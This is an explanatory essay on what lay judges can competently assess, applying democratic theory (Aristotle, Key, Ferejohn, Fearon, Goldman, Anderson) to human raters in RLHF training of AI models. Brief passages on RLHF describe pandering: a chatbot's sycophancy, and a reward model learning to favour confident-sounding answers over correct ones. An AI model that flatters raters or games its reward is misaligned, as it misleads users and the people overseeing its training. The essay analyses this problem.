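# What lay citizens can competently judge, and whether the same principles apply to human raters of AI

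## How voters and AI raters judge work they cannot fully check

Voters decide whether elected officials keep their posts, although few voters could do those officials' work or check it closely. In a similar arrangement, companies that build AI systems pay people to compare and score what a model writes, then use the scores to change how the model behaves. Theorists of democracy have long asked what citizens in this position can judge well enough to hold anyone to account. The same question arises for the people who score AI systems, though few theorists have yet asked it about them.

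When a central bank raises interest rates, almost no voter could follow the forecasts and economic models behind the decision. Voters still have some influence over the bank, because they elect the politicians who appoint its governors and write its mandate. A rater faces a similar difficulty when an AI model has written a program of several thousand lines. In a few minutes, the rater can run the program once or twice and read the model's description of it, but cannot work through the code. The rater must still say whether this program is better than another, and that verdict goes into the model's training.

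Voters and AI raters can both be lay judges, meaning people who must evaluate work without the expertise to check how its maker did it. The term depends on the work being judged and implies nothing about intelligence or schooling, so a heart surgeon is a lay judge of a tax return. Raters judge an AI system's outputs, and developers use their judgements to train or evaluate the system. Many raters hold advanced degrees, but they become lay judges when the work lies outside their field.

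### Principals, agents and what a judge can see

Economists and political scientists call the party who does the work the agent, and the party the work is done for the principal. The agent usually knows more about the work. (This sense of "agent" is different from "AI agents", which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.) When a homeowner hires a roofer, the homeowner is the principal and the roofer is the agent. Citizens are roughly the principals of public officials in the same way. With AI, the roles are divided among more parties. The model does the work, the rater judges it, and the company that pays the rater decides what to do with the judgement.

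The homeowner might look at the roofer's conduct, meaning what the agent did and how, such as which membrane the roofer laid under the tiles and how the roofer sealed the joint around the chimney. Or the homeowner might look at the result, meaning how that conduct affected the people it was supposed to serve, such as whether the bedrooms stay dry. A judge who sees only the result will sometimes blame or praise the wrong roofer, because a botched roof can survive a mild winter and a sound one can lose tiles in a freak storm. Formal models of re-election rely on the same distinction. In the models in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, 2014), the voter always observes his own welfare but only sometimes observes the policy that produced it.

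Retrospective judgement means approving or rejecting an agent based on past results. People can use it for sanctioning, which gives an agent a reason to perform well through reward or the threat of removal, as when the homeowner holds back the last payment until the roof has been through a winter. They can also use it for selection, which means picking agents whose past performance suggests they will do well in future, as when the homeowner hires the roofer whose other roofs in the street have not leaked. A vote against a government can do both, which is partly why it is hard to tell from the outside what voters think they are doing.

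Testimony is what an agent says about its own work, reasons or reliability, such as a roofer's assurance that the chimney joint will last twenty years. A homeowner who cannot test the assurance can still ask former customers whether the roofer is honest. This is second-order assessment, which means judging whether a source deserves belief instead of judging the claim itself. Pandering means choosing what the agent expects the judge to approve over what the agent has reason to think is better. A roofer who has worked out what the homeowner will look at might pander by spending the money on handsome tiles and skimping on the timber beneath them.

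### Why a voter may reasonably stay ignorant

Ilya Somin, a law professor who reviewed US surveys up to 2004, reports that majorities did not know who controls monetary policy, so most voters would not have known whose reasoning to check. In the National Election Study of 2000, respondents correctly answered an average of 14.4 out of 31 fairly basic questions, and about a quarter did no better than guessing. These figures are old and American, but Somin's explanation, that ignorance of politics is largely rational, does not depend on the year or the country.

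Suppose that a voter would gain $1,000 if the better candidate won, that one vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the election, and that a few weeks of study would raise the voter's chance of picking the better candidate by 20 percentage points. The study is worth $1,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 0.2 to the voter, or two thousandths of a cent. The same person would read reviews before buying a car, because their choice determines which car they get. Economists call an informed electorate a public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they study, so too few people study.

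Somin extends this to people who care only about others, arguing that they would do better to give the time to charity because their ballots almost certainly won't change the result. This argument is shakier, because the stakes for an altruist grow with the population while the chance of casting the deciding vote shrinks. If 100 million people would each gain $1,000 from the right result, the same weeks of study are worth about $2,000 to someone who counts everybody's gain equally. Whether that does more good than charity depends on the numbers. But an ordinary voter who has a job, a family and little free time, and who cares somewhat about others, can still know little about interest rates without being foolish or lazy.

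Behavior that is reasonable for each voter may still be bad for all of them. Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins named this worry in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998). They start from the common belief that democracy requires more of people than most can manage, and that effective self-government is impossible if the gap is too wide. In the passage that Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita quote, the dilemma is that the people who must make reasoned choices in a democracy "may not be capable of doing so". But Lupia and McCubbins do not think a lack of information proves that voters are incapable. A Newswise release about the book (1998) describes a voter who decides using some recollections and ten minutes with a sample ballot, and Lupia is willing to call such choices reasoned. Somin is not persuaded that these shortcuts make up for what voters don't know.

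### How ratings train a model

A language model first learns to predict the next words in a vast body of human text. This makes it fluent, but it will also reproduce whatever the text contained, including abuse and errors. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the model towards outputs that human raters prefer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes RLHF in four steps.

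In ranking, raters order several answers to the same prompt by some criterion, such as which is more helpful or less harmful. They normally give immediate ratings, at the end of an interaction. Hindsight ratings come later, once the rater knows the consequences.

When more than one rater judges the same answers, the developer has to combine their judgements. If seven raters out of ten prefer answer A, the developer can record only that A won, or can record the 70% and so keep the disagreement in the data. The choice depends on whether the developer thinks raters are there to extend the designers' own judgement, to supply evidence or to exercise some authority of their own.

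In the third step the developer uses the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that gives a score to any output whatever, including the great majority that no rater will ever see. The usual method borrows a statistical formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

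Equal scores mean an even chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead means a chance of about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit raters' choices.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the last two steps and adjust the model directly from the preference data. Coyne holds that nearly everything one can say about the raters' role also applies to these methods.

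Withholding payment gives a roofer a reason to do better, which the roofer may ignore, whereas the reward in RLHF changes the model itself. And because the reward model generalises, a mistake that raters make consistently also affects the scoring of answers they never saw. If they tend to prefer a confident explanation to a correct program, the reward model will give higher scores to confident answers, across millions of them.

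### Who the raters are, and how much machines have taken over

People still do this work in large numbers. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations and rating and criticising the replies. Part of their task was to make the chatbot less sycophantic, a fault very close to pandering. Anthropic confirmed that it uses human review too. The following week, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported, citing an internal document, that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors.

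The fullest account of the workforce is a feature by Josh Dzieza for The Verge and New York Magazine, based on interviews with more than 30 workers and published in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, said about 30,000 people worked for it each week. Scale AI, a competitor, claimed to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. Both figures come from the companies and serve as advertising. The recruits include lawyers, bankers, chefs, private detectives, archivists and police sergeants, and many come because other work has become scarce. One woman, a former content marketer whose work AI had largely automated, spent a project scoring a chatbot's conversations with people who seemed to be practising their English. She rated the chatbot's tone and how well it followed instructions, which took no special training.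 But *Feeding the machine*, an account of the data trade, notes that only someone with medical training can say whether medical advice is good.

How long raters get for a single judgement is harder to establish, and it plainly varies between projects. Some of Mercor's contractors log ten hours a week and others forty or more, according to Fortune (2026). Dzieza describes a retail specialist whose time limit for a task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half, but she was writing problems that would defeat a model, which takes far longer than rating an answer. The downward trend is probably more informative than the figures, since nearly every worker he interviewed described shrinking time limits and growing demands. A screenwriter on another project switched off the monitoring software while reading the instructions, to look faster. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union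 report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity on data workers in the United States, also lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among their working conditions.

Employers withhold some information from raters. Projects run under code names, the customer is called only "the client", and workers must guess what their judgements are for, whereas a voter who knows nothing about monetary policy could look it up. Like voters, raters also have little incentive to judge carefully because each is one of many, although one rating among hundreds counts for much more than one vote among millions. A contractor who had rated models for several companies told Cox about choosing answers at random, or deliberately choosing the worst, and doubted that it made much difference when hundreds of others were rating too.

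Machines now do part of the checking, most completely in software. A computer can test whether code compiles and prints the right output, and a model can improve by trial and error against such tests without a rater. But a test covers only what its author thought to test, so a long program is still hard for a rater to check. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars having professionals write rubrics, which are detailed lists of what a good answer must contain. Other workers grade the rubrics or apply them to a chatbot's answers, and machines can do some of the work of applying them. Mercor's own benchmark grades models in medicine, law, consulting and investment banking using rubrics that its contractors helped write.

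AI can also replace the human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test of when a developer can justify replacing human annotators with a language model. In trials with six models and ten datasets, replacement was sometimes justified. The models were of GPT-4o's generation, so the result probably understates what AI graders can do now. But such a test measures agreement with human annotators, so a grader that passes will share whatever errors those annotators have in common.

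Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how much of the judging inside AI companies is done by machines as of late 2026. Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, a profile written for investors, concludes that human data work has changed with each stage of the technology but has not disappeared, which fits the reporting from this autumn. People have moved towards writing criteria, finding hard cases and reviewing one another, though many still rate answers one at a time. The line between human and machine judging is also unclear, because some OpenAI contractors use AI for their ratings even though they are forbidden to. Employers have dismissed several for doing so, and one contractor told Cox that colleagues do it "all the time".

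### The principle under test

When judges cannot check all of an agent's work, one response is to ask them to judge only what they can judge well. Whether this works depends on evidence about what lay judges do well and how agents behave once they learn which part of their work the judges will look at.

One view is that lay people should judge results, since they can often tell how they have fared without knowing why. Another is that they should judge whom to trust when they cannot assess the claims themselves. Advocates of a division of epistemic labour, in which different people are responsible for knowing different things, would have lay people set the aims and leave the means to experts. Opponents of all these proposals argue that the demands on lay judges should not be lowered, and that citizens should keep judging the substance of what officials do in their name.

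## The view that lay judges should judge results

In *Politics*, Aristotle argues that people can judge some things they could not make. Someone who could not build a house, for example, can still tell that it is cold in January. He uses this point to answer an objection to letting ordinary people judge officials. According to the objection, only someone who could heal a patient can judge whether a doctor has done it properly, so physicians should answer to other physicians. The same is said of elections, since people who know geometry will choose a geometer well and people who can steer will choose a pilot well. If governing is a skill like these, most citizens should neither elect magistrates nor hold them to account.

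Aristotle gives two replies. The first is that people who are poor judges individually may be as good as the experts when they meet as a body, because each notices something different, just as a feast to which many contribute is better than a dinner paid for by one person. The second, which applies even to a single judge, is that people can recognise the quality of some things without knowing how to make them. The master of a house judges it better than the builder does, the pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter does, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook does.

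Unlike the other two judges, the pilot is also an expert, though in steering rather than carpentry. All three qualify as judges because they use the thing they judge. The argument therefore supports judgment by whoever lives with the result, which in politics is nearly everybody, but not by a passer-by who has never been inside the house. Aristotle was answering an objection about medicine, but his examples are easier cases, because it is fairly clear who caused the result. If a house is cold, the builder is an obvious suspect, but a patient whose fever has gone cannot tell whether the doctor cured it or it would have passed anyway. Aristotle was cautious about how far his answer went, and he approved of the arrangement he credited to Solon, under which the people elected officials and called them to account but did not hold office singly.

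In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), John Dewey argued against people who wanted experts to govern in place of a public they considered ignorant. He wrote that the wearer of a shoe "knows best that it pinches and where it pinches", even if the shoemaker is the best judge of the remedy. The wearer need not be a good judge of shoes to know this one thing, which the shoemaker could not learn from studying leather. Dewey argued that even wise experts stop being wise if they govern as a separate class, because they lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve.

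But Dewey wanted the public to do more than report where the shoe pinched. He wanted better debate, and he wanted experts to publish their findings. Most people would not have to carry out the inquiries, but they would have to judge what the findings meant for their common concerns. Dewey therefore only partly supports the view that lay people should judge results and nothing else.

### Voting on the past

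The American political scientist V. O. Key used this idea to explain how elections work. Key died in 1963 before finishing the manuscript, and his student Milton Cummings published it in 1966 as *The Responsible Electorate*. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Key, V. O., Jr. 1908-1963* (2011), the book's best-known phrase, "Voters are not fools", comes from its central theme, that voters are impressively rational given the choices they face.

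Key admitted that many people, whom he called standpatters, vote for the same party every time. According to the summary on Econlib (2010), the "switchers" ultimately decide elections, and they reward success and punish failure. Key used Franklin Roosevelt's run of victories to test the rival explanation that switchers follow a candidate's personality, and concluded that personality mattered only a little. In his account, voters judge what has already happened and influence the future only by approving or disapproving of the past.

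Judging by results leaves officials a good deal of freedom. John Ferejohn's *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (1986) takes from Key the point that officials who expect voters to judge their performance have reason to be diligent and to use their initiative when something unexpected happens between elections. If a bank fails two years into a term, voters can hold the government to account for the results even if no candidate mentioned banks in the campaign, whereas they could not if they judged only by promises.

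Morris Fiorina's *Retrospective Voting in American National Elections* (1981) also has voters looking back, but it draws on two earlier views of why the record matters. Key's switcher judges the government on its record. The economist Anthony Downs had argued in 1957 that voters should choose whoever is likely to perform best in future, which makes the record only evidence for that prediction. In Fiorina's account, voters keep a running tally of how each party has performed and use it to form expectations, and their party loyalty is largely that tally. Wikisum's *Fiorina*, a set of graduate students' notes, treats this explanation of party loyalty as the book's main point, because social psychologists had regarded party loyalty as a simple, thoughtless attachment.

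So a standpatter, whom Key largely dismissed, may be someone with a long memory. A single bad term may also be enough to make Key's switcher change parties, whereas Fiorina's voter weighs it against earlier terms. In principal-agent terms, Key's voter is mainly sanctioning, while Fiorina's is closer to selecting.

Fiorina gave the 1980 US election as an example of a verdict on results. Ronald Reagan won the presidency, the Republicans took the Senate for the first time since 1954, and commentators spoke of a turn to the right. Later research supported a less sweeping conclusion, that voters had rejected Jimmy Carter's failed leadership. The winner learns very little from such a vote about which policies people want, but voters can use it to remove a government they think has failed without knowing what would have worked.

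Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita place Key and Fiorina among the early defenders of ill-informed voters. A forum post, *Seemingly Irrational Voting*, states the defence simply. It imagines a voter who does not know which policies work, which parts of life politics can affect, or whose credentials to believe, and who may know that a persuasive speaker could convince them of anything. The best rule for this voter is to keep the government if life has improved and replace it if life has got worse. The voter will sometimes mistake luck for good or bad government, but a government that expects most people to vote this way has no better strategy than improving most people's lives. It cannot win these votes through eloquence, because the rule ignores what anyone says. This is an advantage over any method that requires the judge to assess arguments or explanations.

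### A voter who sees only results

Ferejohn tested this intuition by asking how voters should behave if they want officials to serve them. Once in office, a politician has no reason to keep a promise that voters cannot enforce, so sensible voters ignore promises and judge politicians by what they have recently done for them.

In the model, an official's performance is effort multiplied by conditions. The official sees the conditions before deciding how hard to work, but the voter sees only the performance. The voter therefore cannot tell whether a sluggish economy reflects a lazy finance minister in good times or a hard-working one in bad times. The voter can only set a standard and re-elect the official if performance reaches it.

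A simplified version shows how this works. Let conditions, t, take any value from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Performance is effort times t, so reaching a standard K takes effort of K/t, and suppose that this is also what it costs the incumbent. Re-election is worth 1. The incumbent will then do exactly K or nothing at all, since exceeding the standard earns nothing extra and falling short wastes the effort. Trying is worthwhile if K/t is no more than 1, which means that t must be at least K. The chance of that is 1 − K, so average performance is

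K × (1 − K).

If the voter sets a standard of 0.5, the incumbent meets it in half of all terms, and average performance is 0.25. The incumbent meets an easy standard of 0.2 in four terms out of five, but performance in those terms is low, so the average is 0.16. A standard of 0.8 also gives an average of 0.16, because the incumbent performs excellently in one term out of five and does no work in the other four, when conditions are visibly not good enough to meet the standard.

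A voter who knows nothing about effort or conditions can therefore still discipline an official. If the voter re-elected everybody, performance would be zero. But raising the standard for re-election helps only up to 0.5. Above that, the loss from incumbents who give up exceeds the gain from those who keep trying.

In this example, a voter who could also see conditions could demand a performance of exactly t each time, the most the incumbent would be willing to deliver. Average performance would then be 0.5, twice what the voter gets by judging results alone. Ferejohn argues more generally that the more information officials have that voters lack, the more of the benefits of office the officials can keep. He compares his model with an earlier one by Robert Barro, in which fully informed voters can demand so much that an official no longer cares whether they stay in office.

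Judging by results is also unfair to officials. A voter who uses the best standard removes half of all incumbents, and because the politicians in the model are identical, those removed have lost through bad luck. The voter cannot make allowances for bad luck, because officials would then blame difficult conditions every time.

### What the simple version leaves out

The value of re-election is fixed at 1 above. In Ferejohn's full model, it depends on the rewards of office, how much the future matters to the official, and the chance of returning to office after a defeat. The more an official wants to keep the job, the more the voter can ask, up to a point. An official who expects to return soon has less to fear from losing, so Ferejohn concluded that voters have less control in a two-party system than in one with many parties.

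The standard also stays the same from term to term. Ferejohn thought this was best for the voter, but Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment also titled *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found that his derivation mistakenly left out the effect of later standards on earlier effort. If voters are going to be strict in the tenth term, holding office is worth less in every term before it, so officials have less reason to work for re-election. The voter does better by starting strict and becoming more lenient. When conditions are evenly spread, effort has a constant cost and defeated officials never return, the incumbent's chance of re-election should start at 50%, rise to about 62% in the next term and eventually approach 68%. The warning against too much strictness still holds, and the effect on earlier effort is a second reason for it.

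The model also has only one voter, which is a more serious omission. Suppose there are many voters, each of whom cares only about their own share of what the government provides and sets a minimum share for supporting the incumbent. The incumbent needs only a bare majority and will satisfy whichever majority asks for least. Anyone left out would have done better by asking for less, so voters undercut one another until they all demand nothing and receive nothing. They regain control if they agree to judge the incumbent by the total provided instead. Ferejohn concludes that controlling politicians seems to require "a refusal to vote selfishly".

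This is a problem for the shoe argument. Each wearer knows where their own shoe pinches, but voters who judge a government only by how they themselves have fared can lose control of it altogether. They need to judge how the whole country has fared, which nobody can feel directly. They have to learn it from statistics and news reports, so even when they judge by results, they still depend on other people's testimony and have to decide which sources to trust.

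### Punishing the last official or choosing the next

The voter's threat in Ferejohn's model is believable because the politicians are all the same. As Gieczewski and Li explain, the voter is no worse off replacing an official and no better off keeping one, so has no reason to abandon any standard. James Fearon, in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999), considered what happens when politicians differ.

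Fearon defines one person as accountable to another if the first is understood to be acting on the other's behalf and the other has the power to reward or sanction them for how they do it. Elections seem to fit this definition, but they also decide who will govern next, and by the time people vote, they can't change how much effort officials made last term. As Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita explain Fearon's argument, a rational voter uses past results only to predict future ones. This holds even if past results are only slightly informative. Voters who think one candidate is slightly more likely to govern well will choose that candidate, whatever standard they had in mind before.

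Suppose voters have said they expect 0.5, politicians now differ in ability, and an incumbent delivers 0.4. Voters should remove this incumbent to keep the standard believable. But 0.4 may be good evidence that this one is abler than the average challenger, in which case voters who care about the next term will keep the incumbent. Future incumbents will then have less reason to reach 0.5. They will also have less reason to do so if voters replace an incumbent who met the standard with a challenger who looks a little better.

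Voters would be better off if they could commit in advance to a rule that balanced the two aims, but nothing holds them to it on election day. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita show that somewhat irrational voters are therefore often better off than fully rational ones. This follows from Fearon's point, because a voter who punishes out of stubbornness or anger may keep up a threat that a calculating voter would abandon.

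How serious the conflict is depends on how politicians differ. In the model used by Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2018), some politicians work hard regardless and others only under threat. A poor result is then both a reason to punish an official and a sign that the official is the kind who needs a threat, so a voter who wants to sanction and a voter who wants to select will vote the same way. When politicians differ in ability, the two voters may vote differently.

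### What judging by results requires

Lay judges can judge results only if they can see them. People can tell that a house is cold, but not that a raised embankment has prevented a flood. *Seemingly Irrational Voting* suggests that voting on results helps explain why governments struggle to act on pandemic prevention and the national debt, where success largely means that bad things don't happen, or don't happen yet.

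The results also have to appear before the judge next decides whether to keep the agent. An official can make life pleasant now in ways that make it worse after they leave office, and a voter who judges by results will reward this. *Seemingly Irrational Voting* treats the problem as serious and leaves open whether it entirely defeats the strategy of judging by results.

The judge must also be able to attribute the result to the agent. This connection can be quite loose. In Ferejohn's model, the voter never separates effort from luck and still gets half of what a fully informed voter would. But effort must make some difference to the result, and the voter must at least know who is in charge. One reply to *Seemingly Irrational Voting* points out that if a faction has real power but voters do not see it as governing, it has an incentive to make people's lives worse, because voters will blame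 its opponents. Researchers disagree about how well real voters distinguish an official's work from events outside the official's control.

Finally, it must not be too late to change course. Ferejohn's voter loses one term to a bad official and can then elect another. Voters who discover that a war was a mistake can punish the government that started it, which may deter later governments from doing the same, but this does not undo the war. Losing an election is also a very small penalty for the worst harms.

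These requirements conflict. Waiting usually makes results clearer, but it also allows more time for other causes to affect them and leaves less time to correct a mistake. The effects of a pension reform may take thirty years to become clear. By then the minister responsible has retired, several governments have altered the scheme, and the people it left worse off are too old to save more.

### Rating what came of an AI system's work

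Applied to AI, this view implies that raters should judge the results of a model's advice or work rather than how it reads. Aristotle, Ferejohn and Fearon were writing about politics, so this application is an inference from their arguments. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter demanding that a landlord return a deposit. An immediate rating would reflect whether the letter seems firm, clear and well informed, while a hindsight rating could reflect whether the tenant got the money. Researchers have begun to train models on hindsight ratings.

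The same requirements apply. The tenant may never report what happened, or may get the money months after the developer has finished training the model. The landlord might have paid without the letter, or the tenant might have rewritten half of it. And if the question had been about the dose of a medicine, the person who took it could have been harmed before anyone learned the result.

Ferejohn's warning about strict standards has a rough parallel in training. If a task is so hard that every attempt fails and gets the same score, training can't favour one attempt over another. An incumbent stops trying because effort no longer improves the chance of re-election, but such a standard is useless in training even if the model makes no such calculation. Fearon's conflict looks less troublesome. Voters can't commit themselves to a standard, but a developer can write a scoring rule in advance and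 have software apply it thousands of times, without excusing a poor result because the model is able.

The harder problem is who does the rating. Aristotle trusted the guest's opinion of the feast because the guest had eaten it, and the tenant likewise experiences the result of the letter. A contractor paid to score the tenant's conversation has to judge the letter without knowing its result, unless the tenant reports back and the company passes the report on.

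## The view that lay judges should judge whom to trust

Lay judges who can't wait for results, or will never hear about them, can instead judge whether to trust the person making the claim. A patient who can't assess a diagnosis can find out where the doctor trained and whether a second doctor agrees. Several theorists think citizens can handle technical policy questions in much the same way, through second-order assessment of the people who advise and govern them.

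Walter Lippmann, an American journalist, came to a version of this view in *The Phantom Public* (1925) because he thought that a citizen competent to judge every public question was an unattainable ideal. He compared it to a fat man's ambition to be a ballet dancer. He did not think more information would help, since railroads already published accounts of their business and hardly anyone read them apart from a few executives, bankers, regulators and shippers. He described members of the public as joining a dispute in the middle of the third act and leaving before the last curtain, able only to side for or against the people who are acting. He regarded a vote as a promise of support rather than an expression of what the voter thinks about policy.

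Lippmann therefore wanted signs that outsiders could recognise without understanding the substance of a dispute, but that were still relevant to settling it. The signs should show which side was acting under a workable rule and which was merely asserting its own will. During a strike, a commuter who doesn't know what a train driver should earn may still notice that one side has kept to the agreed procedure for settling disputes and the other has abandoned it. This helps the commuter decide whom to support, but to judge whether the railway's bridges are safe, the commuter needs signs of who knows about bridges.

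### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered a novice who must choose between two experts who contradict each other. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replied that a layperson can lack those reasons and still have grounds for thinking that one expert has better reasons than the other. He examined five possible sources of such grounds: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise by qualified people (including degrees and other credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

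The experts' arguments are hard for a novice to use, since only a specialist can check their premises. But a novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none. Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first expert knows more. He is warier of speed and fluency, which a witness can learn from coaching.

Counting how many other experts agree looks easier, but the count means little unless they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose a novice thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that expert X would endorse it with a probability of 80% if it were true and 20% if it were false. X's endorsement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

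P(X endorses it | true) / P(X endorses it | false) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

X's endorsement moves the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. If expert Y is equally reliable and worked independently, Y's endorsement multiplies the odds by 4 again, raising the probability to about 94%. But if Y is a disciple who repeats whatever X believes, Y would have agreed with X whether the claim was true or false. Y's endorsement then leaves the odds unchanged, and the novice should stay at 80% however many disciples X has. A colleague who read X's work critically falls between these cases. If the colleague would agree with X 90% of the time when X is right and 45% of the time when X is wrong, the colleague's agreement doubles the odds to 8:1, or about 89%.

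Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea. But he argues that Goldman's principle about dependent experts is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption. If the followers of an expert X chose X after comparing several rivals, their choice is some evidence that X is reliable, though it adds nothing for a novice who already knows exactly how reliable X is.

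Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners pass people who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners themselves accept. Examinations therefore don't correct errors that a whole profession shares. An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can learn who paid for a study without understanding oncology. A bias that affects everyone in a field, such as a shared habit of exaggerating results to attract funding, is much harder to detect.

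Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may later become one that anybody can check. This is his reply to the objection that a novice who can't tell whether an expert is right now presumably couldn't tell last time either. Very few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on the day will know. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner can tell whether a repair worked. Repeated success is unlikely to be luck when there are thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor chooses a medicine.

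Track records also support other kinds of evidence. Once novices have identified a few real experts by their successes, they have some reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend. Without track records, credentials might show only that members of a profession approve of one another.

Lay judges who rely on a track record are still judging results, but they use the results of earlier cases to decide whom to believe in a case whose result nobody knows yet. Somebody must have seen those earlier results and recorded them fairly. Goldman admits that novices can get this information only occasionally, and that a juror can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. Clark, in *How Can We Assess Whether to Trust Collectives of Scientists?*, adds that even highly competent scientists often fail to get the results they aim for, and that memories and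 records can be badly skewed.

### A test for citizens, and the case of climate science

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, was more optimistic than Goldman. She was concerned with democratic legitimacy, because responsible policy has to rely on science that most citizens can't evaluate, which seems to leave them unable to do their part in a democracy. She argued that citizens can instead judge whom to believe, and that this takes only a high-school education and the ability to search the web.

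In her account, a citizen should ask about a scientist's expertise, honesty and epistemic responsibility. She ranks expertise from laypeople, through scientists with doctorates in other fields, to researchers who publish in the field and then its leaders. The weight a person's word deserves rises steeply near the top of this ranking. Honesty is easier to disprove than to prove, so she lists warning signs: a conflict of interest, past fraud, selective use of data, and persistent misrepresentation of opponents.

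Epistemic responsibility means answering to other people who know the subject. Scientists fail this test if they refuse to share data without good reason, go to the press before making their case to other experts, or keep repeating a claim after others have refuted it. Anderson imagines someone who denies evolution because there are no fossils intermediate between species. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that this is no answer. But if the denier had falsely replied that two of the animals were reptiles, the reply would have had the form of a rational answer, and the listener could not have faulted it on these grounds, because the test catches only people who don't respond.

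Finally, the citizen should find out whether trustworthy experts agree. Anderson recommends suspending judgement until they do, then accepting their consensus even if a handful of scientists dissent. Evidence of a consensus can come from reviews of published research, surveys of experts, or statements by leading scientific bodies. These criteria are still in use, and a Reuters Institute paper on journalism and experts (2026) has a section on them.

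Anderson tried the method on global warming in April 2010, using only what someone could find through the first few results of a simple Google search. Wikipedia's articles led her to a review of climate papers in which 75% endorsed or assumed that humans were changing the climate, 25% took no position and none disagreed. In a survey of climatologists actively publishing on climate change, 97% said human activity contributed significantly to warming. Thirty-two national science academies endorsed the theory.

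Readers could use the same articles to examine the other side. A petition against the theory had a claimed 31,072 signatures, but only 3,697 of the signers said they had a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth science. When *Scientific American* sampled 30 of those who claimed a doctorate in climate science, it found one active researcher and six people who said they would not sign again.

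A reader can also see, without knowing any climate science, that the two sides responded differently to criticism. In 2003, critics attacked a well-known reconstruction of temperatures over the past thousand years. The US National Academy of Sciences investigated and found errors, but confirmed the substance of the result. One of the original researchers published corrected work based on better data, while critics kept alleging fraud and ignored both the investigation and the corrections.

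Yet American opinion was moving away from the scientists. In a Gallup poll that Anderson cites, 48% of respondents in 2010 thought claims about the seriousness of global warming were exaggerated, up from 30% in 2006. The share who believed that most scientists thought warming was occurring fell from 65% to 50% over the same period. These figures cover only one country and a short period, and Anderson notes a dispute over whether poor wording exaggerated the public's doubts. But they are awkward for her, because her test was supposed to make it easy to discover that a consensus existed.

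She concludes that citizens can make these judgements but are often not disposed to, partly because reporters "balanced" scientists against people with little evidence and many Americans mainly heard from those who shared their politics. She also draws on experiments by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who showed people photographs and impressive credentials of supposed authors on climate science. When an author was quoted as calling warming a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted him as a trustworthy expert, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the author called the risk low, the figures were 51% and 86%. The credentials had not changed, so many participants must have been judging the expert partly by his conclusion, which second-order assessment is meant to avoid.

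### When a listener can learn from a speaker

Goldman and Anderson mostly look for signs that a person is trustworthy, while Lupia and McCubbins also look at the speaker's incentives. According to Landa (2019), in *Information, Knowledge, and Deliberation*, Lupia and McCubbins start from the view that voters usually have more information than they can process. Voters can manage by deferring to people who know more, but many people who don't deserve voters' trust want it.

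Lupia and McCubbins hold that listeners can learn from a speaker they perceive as knowledgeable and as sharing a common interest with them. A dairy farmer who has not read a trade bill may reasonably follow the advice of a farmers' association that has, since the association wants what is good for dairy farms. The farmer would have less reason to follow a brother who wants the same thing but knows no more about the bill, or an importer's lawyer who knows every clause but wants something else. The listener's perceptions also have to be correct, because someone who wrongly thinks a speaker is knowledgeable and shares their interest will be persuaded without learning anything true.

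Three outside forces can substitute for a common interest. The first is verification, the chance that someone else will check what the speaker says, and the second is a penalty for lying. Suppose a mechanic would make $300 by telling a customer that sound brakes need replacing, and an inspector uncovers one such lie in five. A $1,000 fine would cost the mechanic an average of $200 per lie, so lying would still be profitable. A $2,000 fine would cost an average of $400, so the customer could believe the mechanic without assuming the mechanic is honest. The third force is costly effort. A company that spends a million dollars fighting a regulation shows that it has a lot at stake, even if its spokespeople talk only about the public good.

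These forces give lay judges something to assess besides character, though they can't make an ignorant speaker knowledgeable. A customer who knows that inspections are frequent and fines are heavy can rely on many mechanics without investigating any of them, provided the inspectors do their job.

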